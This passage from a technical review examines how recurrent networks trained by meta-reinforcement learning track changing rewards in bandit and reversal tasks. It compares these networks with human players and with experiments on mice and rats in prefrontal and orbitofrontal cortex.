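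Even that relation doesn't prove that the network estimates volatility. The exact learner for the reversal task described earlier assumes a fixed hazard rate, but outcomes move its belief more when it is uncertain. Frequent reversals keep it uncertain more of the time, so a delta-rule fit could give it a higher α in volatile episodes. The control doesn't rule this out, because a delta rule's updates don't depend on confidence.

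Timing could help separate the two explanations. At the start of an episode the network has no information about how volatile the payoffs will be, so its response to outcomes should be the same in both types of episode and differ only later. A fit to ten whole episodes averages over this change. A better test would compare the network's responses to a loss after the same recent outcomes, such as five rewards in a row, in episodes that had been stable or volatile before those outcomes. The exact learner with a fixed hazard rate would respond almost identically in both, while a network that had inferred the volatility would respond more strongly in the volatile episodes.

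Wang and colleagues also conclude that the delta rule only approximates the procedure the network learned. Adding a lapse rate, which allows for choices unrelated to the estimated payoffs, improved the fit. None of their models included a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. Such a tendency can look like slow learning because both delay switching arms.

### Four drifting arms and human players

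When the arms are independent, an agent learns about an arm only by choosing it, so it has to decide when to check arms it has not chosen recently. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) studied this with four arms whose payoffs drift independently around 50 points.

Tuzsus and colleagues first compared 24 network designs, combining two kinds of recurrent unit, two training algorithms, three settings of the bonus for varied choices, and the presence or absence of noise in the hidden units. The noise is larger when the hidden activity changes more from one trial to the next. The design with the lowest regret was an LSTM with noise, trained by actor-critic without the bonus. They then compared 30 networks of this design with 31 men who had played the same bandits for 300 trials.

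The networks and the men had similar regret. The data were about four times as probable if the groups did not differ as if they did, which is moderate evidence that they performed equally well. But their experience was very different, since each network had trained on 15 million choices (50,000 episodes of 300 trials).

They also played differently. The median network switched arms on 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for the median person. To describe the difference, Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models of choice. Their main analysis used one in which the probability of choosing arm i is proportional to

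exp(β[mᵢ + φsᵢ + ρHᵢ]).

mᵢ is the arm's estimated payoff and sᵢ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Hᵢ is a running average of how often the agent has recently chosen the arm. If φ is positive, the agent favours arms with more uncertain estimates, which is called directed exploration. If ρ is positive, it tends to repeat its choices regardless of reward, which is called perseveration.

The estimates come from a Kalman filter, which works like a delta rule whose learning rate rises with uncertainty. Choosing an arm reduces uncertainty about its payoff and ignoring it increases that uncertainty, so an outcome from a long-ignored arm changes its estimate more.

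| Median value | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Perseveration, ρ | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Directed exploration, φ | −0.23 | 1.32 |
| Choices the fitted model predicted | 79% | 67% |

The values of ρ are in points. If we ignore uncertainty, after an agent has chosen one arm for a long time, another arm has to look about 17 points better before the typical network is equally likely to choose it, compared with about 10 points for the typical person. Staying with the same arm can work well when payoffs drift slowly, because the arm that was best a few trials ago is usually still good. The networks lost fewer points while checking other arms, but they took longer than people to find better ones.

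The negative φ suggests that the networks avoided uncertain arms, but the evidence for avoidance is weaker than the evidence that they did not seek these arms out. Models with and without φ fitted the networks' choices almost equally well. Tuzsus and colleagues also checked their method by simulating players with known parameters and recovering those parameters from the players' choices. This worked well for φ and ρ, but the simulated values were typical of people. The median network's ρ is about 2.5 standard deviations above the simulated average, so the check is less informative about networks.

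The hidden activity partly indicates when the networks switched arms. Tuzsus and colleagues reduced it to the three directions in which it varied most and found a cluster of states for each arm. The clusters overlapped when the network's value output, its prediction of future reward, was low, and most switches happened there. The value signal in the hidden activity had a correlation of 0.97 with the last reward. This resembles a rule of staying after a good outcome and leaving after a bad one, although that rule alone would produce far more switches. The networks may also have used earlier rewards. They usually stayed with one slowly drifting arm, so the last reward would be close to an average of several recent ones.

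A separate model used the network's hidden activity to predict which arm it chose. The model was correct on 99.6% of trials when the network stayed with the same arm and 70% when it switched, compared with 25% by chance, so the switches were not purely random.

### Larger networks explore more

A network may repeat its choices because it lacks the capacity for a more complicated strategy. Binz and Schulz found in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that limiting the description length of a meta-learned algorithm changes how it explores. In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (2025), Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues instead varied the number of hidden units, training 30 networks at each of six sizes, from the 48 units of the earlier study to 576.

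Only the largest networks showed directed exploration reliably above zero. Their average φ was 0.80, compared with 1.48 for people, and the test for a difference was inconclusive. The large networks also chose less randomly than the small ones. But they still perseverated more than people, and they switched on only 12.9% of trials. Network size therefore partly explains the failure to explore in the earlier study, but not the tendency to repeat choices.

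It is less clear that the extra exploration helped. Average regret fell from 1,394 at 48 units to 1,209 at 576, but the statistical evidence for a difference was inconclusive. Networks with higher φ had lower regret across all 180 networks, but the relation was not significant among the largest networks alone. Flimm and colleagues retrained two of the largest networks after they performed extremely badly, so the results for that group leave out some training failures.

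The payoffs drifted faster in training than in the test, with a variance of 10 per trial instead of 2.8. For an arm chosen on every trial, with a reward noise variance of 16, the ideal Kalman learning rate is about 0.53 in training and 0.33 in the test. The fitted model assumed the test value. If a network had kept the higher rate from training, the fit could not have shown this directly, and the error might have affected the estimates of φ and ρ. Flimm and colleagues think the networks adapted, citing separate work on training at different volatilities.

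### Detecting a reversal and anticipating one

Van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte (2024), in *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, tested a much smaller network on reversals. They call it RECOLLECT, and designed it to learn using only information available at each connection. Each of its memory units holds a value M, which changes on every trial:

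M ← kM + (1 − k)C

Each update moves M toward C, a new value computed from the current input, at a learning rate of 1 − k, where k is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate also depends only on the current input, so a loss can produce a larger update than a reward, but a run of earlier losses cannot raise the learning rate.

One arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Each episode lasted 100 pulls, and the network's memory carried over to the next. In one version, the arms swapped reward probabilities after every episode. In the other, a random draw decided which arm would be better, so the better arm stayed the same about half the time. An extra input signaled when an episode had ended. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested each network on 300 more.

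The median network chose the better arm on 99.7% of pulls when the swaps alternated and 94.9% when they were random. With alternating swaps, RECOLLECT had learned that the end-of-episode signal meant the other arm was now better, and it made only about one wrong pull every three episodes. Detecting the swaps from losses cannot explain so few errors, because at a hazard rate of 0.01, an exact learner that has become fully confident in one arm needs four losses in a row before it changes.

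Van den Berg and colleagues measured the signal's effect by training more networks without it on the alternating version. The median number of wrong pulls rose from 99 to 3,661. The paper gives the total as 300,000 pulls, but 300 episodes of 100 pulls make 30,000, and only that total matches the 99.7% accuracy. The table uses the smaller total.

| What the network could know | Wrong pulls per 100 |
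|---|---|
| When the arms swapped, and that they always did | 0.3 |
| When the payoffs might have changed, but not which arm was now better | 5.1 |
| That the arms would swap, with no signal when they did | 12.2 |

In the random version, the signal indicates that the network should start again, but not which arm to choose. An exact learner starting from even odds would make about two wrong pulls per episode, so RECOLLECT was some way from ideal. Many of its errors followed bad luck. The average reward over the previous three trials was 0.23 before a wrong choice and 0.74 before a correct one.

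The networks without a signal come closest to showing that they can detect a swap. In a small example network, the predicted values of the two arms crossed about four trials after a swap. Until then, one gate stayed almost closed to new input, which held the memory steady. It opened as expected rewards failed to arrive. With the signal, the same change took a single trial. But the swaps came every 100 pulls, so even without the signal, a network with a good enough memory could have learned the schedule. Swaps at random times would be a better test of detection.

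### How long payoffs have to last

Lange and Sprekeler suspected that the time between changes would affect what agents learn. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied a similar quantity, the average number of episodes a set of payoffs lasted. They trained a transformer on records of random choices in three-armed bandits. After each episode, the program drew new payoffs with probability 1/n, so each set lasted n episodes on average. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one that knew the best arm, and 0 means it did no better than random choice.

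| Average episodes before new payoffs | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

Any learner would do worse as n falls, so the trained agent's lead over Thompson sampling is more informative than the drop in its own score. Thompson sampling is designed to perform well in the long run, whereas training can favour a strategy suited to payoffs that will soon be replaced. These scores measure reward within a single set of payoffs, so they reflect how well the agent exploits new payoffs more than how quickly it detects that the payoffs have changed.

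The agent also needed enough memory. It scored 0.55 when it could see the last 64 tokens (the units of a transformer's input), but about zero when it could see only the last 32.

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to depend on training that gives an early choice credit for rewards in later episodes. When they removed this credit, the bandit agent still tried different arms at first and then settled on one, with little loss of reward. They suggest that when the agent has little evidence, small differences in its history change which arm it chooses, much as random sampling would. An agent can therefore try neglected arms without having learned that information is valuable. In a small maze, where reaching a reward takes several steps, the credit raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

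## How hidden activity stores and revises reward estimates

With its weights frozen, an agent can keep its estimates only in its hidden state. In an LSTM, this state includes a set of memory cells, each holding one number, c. On every trial, the network updates each cell:

c ← f·c + i·g

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content, g, it takes in. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. The network recomputes f, i and g on each trial from its current input and its previous activity.

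### Gates as learning rates

Suppose f = 1 − α, i = α, and g is the latest reward r. The update becomes

c ← (1 − α)c + αr = c + α(r − c),

which is the delta rule, with c in place of V. For an arm the agent did not choose, f near 1 and i near 0 leave the estimate almost unchanged. In an LSTM the two gates are independent, so training has to find a combination that works. The GRU that Duan and colleagues used has the trade-off built in, as does van den Berg and colleagues' network. A single gate z sets how much of its old activity a unit keeps, and new content makes up the rest, so the learning rate is 1 − z.

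A delta rule's α is constant, but a gate's value depends on the network's activity, so the network can change its learning rate from one trial to the next without changing a weight. To raise the rate after a surprise, the network has to compare the reward with the stored estimate. One gate can't do this alone, because it only adds up its inputs with fixed weights and maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. It can open for a loss when the estimate is high, but the same weights can't also open it for a reward when the estimate is low, because a higher estimate would have to push the gate open after a loss and closed after a reward. Other units therefore have to compute the surprise and send it to the gate.

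A hand-built example shows how this could work. One cell stores the estimate V for an arm, and another stores u, a running average of recent surprise:

u ← 0.5u + 0.5|r − V|

The learning rate is 0.5 on trials where u is above 0.6 and 0.1 on all others, though real gates would move smoothly between the two. The agent chooses the same arm on every trial. The arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 for four trials, then with probability 0.1. V starts at 0.9, and u starts at 0.18, its long-run average for an arm that gives a reward with probability 0.9.

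| Trial | Reward | Surprise u | Rate | V with changing rate | V at α = 0.1 | V at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 5 (after the reversal) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
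| 7 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The isolated loss on trial 2 barely moves the estimate. On trial 6, the second loss in a row, f drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and i rises from 0.1 to 0.5, for that trial only, and the estimate falls below one half. At a constant rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall below one half only after six losses in a row. At a constant rate of 0.5, it responds as quickly to the reversal, but it also falls below one half on trial 2, when nothing has changed.

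### Small networks that predict across change points

Training can produce gates that behave in roughly this way. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained GRU networks with only 11 recurrent units to predict the next digit in 3,200 sequences of 380 zeros and ones. At each step, the probability of a one had a 1/75 chance of changing to a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise stayed the same. They then froze the weights and tested 20 networks of each type on 1,000 new sequences.

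The GRU networks' predictions scored 99 on a scale where always predicting 0.5 scores 0 and the exact Bayesian solution scores 100. A delta rule, with its learning rate fitted to the same training data, fell about ten times as far short of the exact solution as the GRU networks did. A rule that keeps gradually decaying counts of ones and zeros fell about five times as far short.

Foucault and Meyniel then removed one feature of the network at a time. Without gating, each unit computes its new activity from a weighted sum and has no gate to set how much of its old activity it keeps. Without lateral connections, a unit receives its own past activity but not that of other units. Without training of the recurrent connections, their weights stay at their random starting values, and only the output unit learns.

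In another, harder task, the probability of a one depends on the previous digit, so the network has to track two probabilities, each with its own change points. The complete network scored 98 on this task.

| Feature removed | Points lost, one changing probability | Points lost, two changing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Lateral connections | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| Training of the recurrent weights | 11.0 | 29.9 |

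In the hand-built example, the surprise cell needs a lateral connection to control the estimate cell's gate. The large loss from removing these connections in the harder task makes sense for a similar reason, since the network has to use the previous digit to select which estimate to revise.

A large enough network without gating can approximate the same behaviour, but 1,000 ungated units scored only 97.6 on the simpler task. Foucault and Meyniel estimate by extrapolation that it would take more than 10,000 ungated units to match 11 gated ones.

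The networks' adaptation was measured by their effective learning rate, which is the change in the prediction at each step divided by the prediction error. For example, if observing a zero moves the prediction from 0.9 to 0.6, the rate is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The rate was averaged over 10,000 sequences with change points at the same steps. In the GRU networks, it rose after each change and then fell back, with peaks at the same times as in the exact solution and almost as high. In the networks with a feature removed, the rate was higher between changes, and its peaks were lower and came earlier.

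Networks trained on sequences with more frequent changes revised their predictions more overall. Training therefore set the general speed of learning, and the hidden activity adjusted it from moment to moment.

### Reading a variable and altering it

Researchers have three increasingly demanding ways to support the claim that a network stores a variable: decode the variable from the hidden activity, show that the decoded variable varies with behaviour, or show that altering it changes the network's choices. Mikulik and colleagues' control with untrained networks showed that decoding alone is weak evidence.

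Foucault and Meyniel decoded both probabilities in the harder task from a weighted sum of the units' activity. Each decoded probability had a correlation of 0.97 with the exact estimate, although the network needs only one of the two for its next prediction. The researchers also decoded the precision of the estimates, which is high when the evidence leaves little doubt about the probability. In the simpler task, decoded precision had a correlation of 0.82 with the exact precision, even though the network was never trained to output precision.

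When the decoded precision was low, the next digit also moved the prediction further. The correlation between precision and the next effective learning rate was −0.79 in the GRU networks and −0.88 in the exact solution. In networks without gating, precision was confounded with the prediction, so a correlation could arise there even if the network had no separate measure of precision.

A causal test shifted the hidden activity in a direction that changed the decoded precision but not the current prediction. As expected, lower precision raised the next effective learning rate, producing a larger update. The effect disappeared in networks lacking gating, lateral connections or trained recurrent weights. This is good evidence that the GRU networks use precision to set their learning rate. But these networks only make predictions, so the test involved no choices or rewards.

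In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) describe an intervention that did alter choices. They trained 40 networks on a task with two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. These probabilities swapped once per block, on one of the ten middle trials. Activity along one direction in the networks' hidden activity varied with the probability of a reversal, as calculated by a Bayesian model. It generally rose after an unrewarded choice and fell after a rewarded one. Adding up these steps from trial to trial predicted the activity along this direction well.

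Kim and colleagues pushed the activity up or down in this direction shortly before the network chose. Pushing it down delayed the switch to the other option, and pushing it up on the trials before the switch brought the switch forward. Stronger pushes had larger effects, and pushes in a random direction had much less effect. (They found similar activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex but did not perturb it.)

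However, Kim and colleagues trained their networks by supervised learning. They used the Bayesian model to infer when the swap had occurred, and trained the networks to keep choosing the old option until a few trials after the swap and then switch abruptly. The intervention shows that activity in this direction influences choice, but it does not show that training on reward alone would produce the same arrangement.

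*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares networks trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning on a decision task that depends on context. Both can be highly accurate, but activity in the reward-trained networks more often settled into persistent rhythms instead of a constant pattern, especially when the stimulus was ambiguous. The task is not a bandit, so agents trained on changing payoffs may not show the same difference.

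### What reward-trained agents carry between trials

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the hidden state of a meta-RL agent acts as a belief state, a summary of how likely each possible task is given everything the agent has seen. They tested this by comparing the agent's behavior with that of another agent, without reading the hidden activity. The comparison agent had the same kind of network, but they erased its hidden state after each attempt and, from the second attempt on, told it which task it faced. If the ordinary agent's hidden state represents a belief about the task, the two agents should behave alike.

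In a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, both agents chose at random on the first pull and correctly on the other nine, for an average total reward of 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched for the goal on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second.

The tasks are too simple to show a graded belief, although Alver and Precup take the result as confirmation. In their bandit, a single pull reveals the better arm, so the agent's belief that a given arm is better jumps from one half to certainty and stays there. An agent that repeated rewarded choices and abandoned unrewarded ones would also earn 9.5. The payoffs never change during play either, so an agent has no reason to revise what it has learned. The experiment supports the view that the memory identifies the task, but it shows little about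 how a network weighs uncertain or outdated evidence.

Kuo used a bandit that requires a graded belief. Each arm switches at random between two states with different reward probabilities, independently of the other arm. The exact belief and the best policy can both be calculated. In all three versions of this task, reward-trained agents came close to the best possible return, so they can learn nearly optimal choices under changing payoffs as well as constant ones.

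The agents' activity was less orderly than their behaviour. Kuo applied Mikulik and colleagues' two-way translation test and, like them, found that the recurrent layer's state was hard to reconstruct from the exact belief.

These agents also had a narrow layer between the recurrent units and the outputs. Kuo replaced this layer's activity with states translated from the exact beliefs, and the resulting choices earned about the same return as the exact solution. A state built from the belief alone is nearly enough to drive the agent's choices. This is stronger evidence than decoding, because the agent's own output weights produced the choices from the substituted state. But the substitution replaces the whole pattern of activity, so it can't show that one arm's estimate controls a particular choice.

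Kim and colleagues altered the choices of networks trained with supervised learning by intervening on a single variable. Neither Kuo nor Alver and Precup made a comparable intervention in a reward-trained agent.

### How an estimate lasts until the next outcome

A stored estimate is useful only if the network's own dynamics don't erase it. Researchers often study this by looking for fixed points, states that the network's update leaves unchanged. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the usual method, which it traces to Sussillo and Barak. If F(h, x) is the state that follows h when the input is x, a computer holds x constant and searches for states that minimize

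q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖².

At a fixed point, q is zero. The derivatives of F at that point show whether a small displacement grows or shrinks from one step to the next.

The delta-rule cell is a simple example. Its update is F(c) = (1 − α)c + αr, and the derivative with respect to c is 1 − α, provided the gates don't change. If every outcome is a reward and α is above zero, the only fixed point is c = 1, and the gap between c and 1 is multiplied by 1 − α on each trial. If α is zero, the derivative is 1 and every value of c is a fixed point, so the cell can hold any estimate indefinitely.

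In a network with many units, the corresponding structure is a line attractor, a line of states that each persist while displacements away from the line die out. The position along the line can represent an estimate, and each outcome pushes the state one way or the other. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task, such as storing bits or making context-dependent decisions, can have very different weights but the same layout of fixed points. The contrast between supervised and reward-trained networks suggests that the training method can matter too.

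Kim and colleagues found something like a line attractor at the start of each trial, in networks they had also trained to hold their output at zero before choosing. The reversal activity barely changed before the choice. It changed substantially once the network began to choose, although trials that started with different values stayed distinguishable. The researchers say their results are compatible with a line attractor but do not establish one.

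Kim and colleagues also cite earlier networks, trained to detect change points, whose activity did follow a line attractor. Trials in those networks lasted only a few time steps, which left little time for activity to move in other ways. Trials in Kim and colleagues' networks lasted 25 times the units' time constant. A standard meta-RL bandit agent updates its state only once per trial, so its activity can't move within a trial either.

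### Whether there is a separate change detector

The surprise cell in the hand-built example is a change detector, separate from the estimate. It only raises the learning rate when something seems to have changed. A trained network could work this way, or it could update a single belief whose ordinary dynamics produce the same burst of learning.

The exact learner for the reversal task tracks only the probability that arm A is the better one and has no change detector. Each loss divides the odds that A is better by four, and the small chance of a swap before the next trial then moves them slightly closer to even. At a hazard rate of 0.001, the odds are about 749 to 1 after a long run of rewards, and successive losses take them to 158, 38, 9.4, 2.3 and 0.6 to 1. The odds change much more regularly than the probability, whose sharp fall on the fourth loss can look like the response of a change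 detector.

Dividing the odds by four means subtracting a constant from their logarithm. A recurrent unit can keep a running sum of these subtractions if its forget gate stays close to 1, and an S-shaped output function can then turn steady changes in the sum into a sudden switch. A rise in the effective learning rate after a reversal is therefore not evidence that the agent has a separate mechanism for detecting reversals.

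Better evidence for a change detector would come from comparing uncertainty with and without signs of change. At the start of an episode, an agent's reward estimates are very uncertain, but it has no evidence that the rewards have changed. The estimates may be equally uncertain when several losses follow a long stable period, but here the uncertainty comes from evidence of a change. A change detector should respond only in the second case.

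The precision signal in Foucault and Meyniel's networks doesn't meet this standard. It measures uncertainty in general, since precision is low in both cases. It lies along a different direction in the networks' activity than the prediction does, but that doesn't make it a separate mechanism. The exact solution calculates both the prediction and the precision from a single probability distribution, and they were about as independent of each other in the GRU networks as in the exact solution.

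In another, more relevant experiment, they trained some networks on sequences in which the two probabilities always changed at the same time, and others on sequences in which the probabilities changed independently. In the test, a long streak of ones suggested that one probability had changed but gave no direct evidence about the other. The networks trained on simultaneous changes revised their prediction about the other probability more than the other networks did. A shared change signal could explain this, but so could a joint belief about both probabilities. The test measured only predictions, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

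The reversal activity that Kim and colleagues found looks more like a detector, but a single belief about which option is better could also explain it. The activity peaked on the trial when the network switched and then fell, whatever that trial's outcome, while the activity representing choice moved steadily from one option to the other. A belief could produce both patterns because, as the probability that the first option is better falls from 1 to 0, uncertainty rises until the probability reaches one half and then falls. Artificially lowering the reversal activity also strengthened the activity for the old choice, so the intervention affected more than one variable. And because the options swapped only once per block, there was no further swap to detect after the network switched.

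The gates in van den Berg and colleagues' small network depended only on the current input, so any accumulated evidence of a change had to be stored in the memory units.

*Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* describes a network trained by reinforcement learning that combines the two arrangements. The network had to decide when to act and when to wait, in a task where the context also mattered. It learned to filter evidence and reset its activity depending on the context, much as a detector would. But it also updated its estimates of the current state and the context jointly, through approximate Bayesian inference. A network can therefore discard old evidence abruptly as part of a continuous belief update, without a separate unit that signals a change.

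## Comparisons with animal and human learning

Animals can also switch to a better option within a few trials of a change in rewards. Neuroscientists have usually explained this by changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. Meta-RL suggests that slow synaptic changes may instead build a circuit whose activity does the fast learning. Experiments in mice support a division between slow and fast learning, but don't yet show that activity alone stores what an animal has just learned about its rewards.

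### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

In the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine carries a reward prediction error. When a reward is better than expected, certain neurons release a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the synapses that led to the chosen action. In this account, the strengthening occurs mainly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2018) proposed an additional role for dopamine. The aim was to reconcile the standard account with two groups of findings. First, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, so this region looks like a complete reinforcement learning system of its own. Second, dopamine neurons respond to values that an animal has inferred from the structure of a task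 without experiencing them directly. This second group conflicts with an earlier proposal that dopamine supports simple learning from reward while the prefrontal cortex handles task structure, because dopamine signals should then not reflect task structure.

In the new theory, the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus connected to it form one recurrent network. Its inputs and outputs are like the recurrent agent's, but the inputs also include information about what the animal sees. Dopamine drives the outer loop by slowly training the network's synapses over many related tasks, while the inner loop runs in the network's activity.

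If the prefrontal network tracks changing rewards in its recurrent activity, as these agents do, that would explain why prefrontal activity looks like a learning system. It would also explain the dopamine signals, because the expected reward used to calculate the prediction error comes from the prefrontal network. Once the network has learned how a task works, its reward predictions reflect that knowledge, and so do the prediction errors.

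### Simulations with changing rewards

Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested the theory by training LSTM networks on versions of six existing experiments. Most of the networks had 48 units, and all had frozen weights during testing. They aimed to reproduce the main patterns in the data without adjusting the model to fit them closely.

Behrens and colleagues found that people learned faster when payoffs were volatile, and that activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, followed a Bayesian model's estimate of the volatility. One simulation tested the network on a version of their task with 200 trials per episode. In one half of each episode, the better arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the worse arm with probability 0.25. In the other half, the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, and the arms swapped every 25 trials. The network's fitted learning rate was higher when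 payoffs were volatile, as in the 2016 restless bandit.

The training tasks make this result harder to interpret. In volatile periods, the arms swapped with probability 0.2 per trial, but the better arm always gave a reward and the worse arm never did. In stable periods, the arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Fast learning was therefore useful in volatile periods partly because the outcomes contained no noise. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report similar results from networks trained without this link between noise and volatility, but they do not show the data.

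They also found that 37% of the hidden units, about 18 of 48, tracked volatility. The 37% comes from comparing each unit's activity with the true volatility within single episodes. But volatility changed only once per test episode, at the midpoint, so a unit whose activity drifted steadily over time could also be counted. A separate analysis avoided this problem by comparing different episodes at the same trial number, when some were stable and others volatile.

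Wang and Kurth-Nelson emphasize that the network's fitted learning rates were far higher than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the fitted rates scale changes to reward estimates, while the outer loop's rate scales changes to the network's weights.

Another simulation examined how units represent recent events. In the original experiments, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving a reward changed over time. In the simulation, a target's chance of reward grew while the agent ignored it:

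p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹,

where p₀ is the target's baseline probability and n is the number of trials since the agent chose it. A target with a baseline of 0.2 would have a reward probability of about 0.59 when n is 3. The best strategy is therefore to visit the poorer target occasionally. The network, like the monkeys, divided its choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the rewards they gave. Its units encoded the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the value of the choice, all of which also appear in recordings from monkeys' prefrontal neurons.

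### Inferring the value of the other option

A reversal task can show whether a learner uses the relation between two options. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right. Only one side gave juice, and the rewarded side occasionally switched. After the monkey discovered the switch on one side, its dopamine neurons responded differently the next time the target appeared on the other side. The monkey had not yet experienced the new outcome there, so a delta rule with a separate estimate for each target would not produce this response.

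Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network on 100,000 five-trial episodes of this task, with a 50% chance that the rewarded side swapped at the start of each. The network's prediction errors showed the same effect as the monkeys' dopamine neurons. The effect in the network was about as large for inferred values as for experienced ones, whereas the dopamine neurons responded less strongly to inferred values. The network's activity formed separate clusters depending on which side gave rewards, and moved from one to the other after the first outcome that revealed a swap.

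The description of the simulation does not make clear whether the hidden state carried over between episodes. The swaps came between episodes, and the general methods describe resetting the hidden state at the start of every episode, which would have erased the old values. However, the published activity still reflects the old values when a swap occurs, which suggests that the hidden state was not reset in this experiment.

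The networks also learned to use the structure of a two-step task. The agent chose one of two actions, each of which led to its usual second state with probability 0.8 and to the other state with probability 0.2. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. If an action leads to its unusual state and a reward follows, a simple learner will tend to repeat the action, whereas a learner that uses the transition probabilities will choose the other action, which leads to the rewarded state more often.

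The trained network behaved like a learner that uses the task's transition probabilities. A model that used these probabilities explained 89% of the variation in the network's prediction errors, and a simpler model explained almost none of the rest. The network learned to use a model of the transitions even though the outer loop that trained it had no such model built in.

### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity in mice

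The theory predicts that an animal needs synaptic change to acquire a fast learning procedure but not to use it afterwards. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

Mice licked a left or right spout for water. On each trial, each spout had a set probability of being loaded with a reward, which then stayed until the mouse collected it. The two probabilities were either 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.525 and 0.175, and they changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Over several weeks, the mice learned to favor the side that had given more rewards recently.

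To block synaptic change, the researchers gave some mice a protein that, under blue light, inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen synapses. Inhibiting CaMKII prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier strengthening intact. A light inside the brain activated the protein for three seconds after each choice. In a separate experiment, they silenced much of the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13% of trials by using light to activate inhibitory neurons.

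| Manipulation | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block synaptic strengthening | Throughout 30 training sessions | Mice were slower to learn to use recent rewards |
| Block synaptic strengthening | Every other session after training | No detectable change in choices |
| Silence activity before a choice | Some trials after training | Recent rewards had much less influence on that choice |

Five mice with the block and five without it performed similarly for the first five days, then diverged. In the experiment on trained mice, the same light had no detectable effect on five other animals. Hattori and colleagues conclude that this form of plasticity supports slow learning across sessions, while orbitofrontal activity supports choices that depend on recent rewards.

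These experiments are the most direct test of the theory in animals, but the block does not rule out fast synaptic learning because it acts on only one enzyme in one region. Hattori and colleagues note that other forms of plasticity could still operate, including short-lived changes in how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases. Synapses in the striatum could also have changed. With only five mice, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

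The silencing results also complicate a simple comparison with a recurrent agent. The mice largely resumed using reward history on the next trial. If only orbitofrontal activity had stored past rewards, silencing it fully for several seconds should have erased them from memory, as resetting an agent's hidden state does. Either the silencing was incomplete or the information survived elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues think other regions help to maintain and update values. The orbitofrontal cortex may therefore be needed to use a stored estimate without being the only place that stores it.

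On silenced trials, the mice relied more on a preference for one side but did not choose more randomly. This preference drifted slowly over days and did not depend on which half of the brain the researchers silenced. Silencing 30% of the units in trained networks before a choice similarly reduced the use of past rewards and increased fixed preferences.

Recordings from 14 groups of neurons in seven mice showed that value signals became stronger and more stable over training. However, the difference in value between left and right, which should directly guide the choice, became easier to decode in the networks but not in the mice. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned to alternate sides regardless of reward, which makes sense because an uncollected reward stays available. Similar performance can therefore come from different strategies, as Tuzsus and colleagues found when they compared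 networks with people.

### Learning that rewards run out

Mice in that experiment learned to follow recent rewards more closely. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which it is sometimes better to leave just after a reward.

Four rats searched for food in a maze with three areas, called patches, each with two reward ports. The ports gave rewards with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For the first one or two weeks, these probabilities stayed constant for blocks of 60 trials. The researchers then introduced depletion, so that as a rat alternated between the two ports in a patch, each visit lowered the chance of reward at that port on the next visit. The chance recovered only when the rat went to another patch. The preprint describes an 80% discount, but in its behavioral model 1 means no depletion and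 the true value is 0.8. Each visit therefore probably reduced the chance to 80% of its previous value, for example from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.51.

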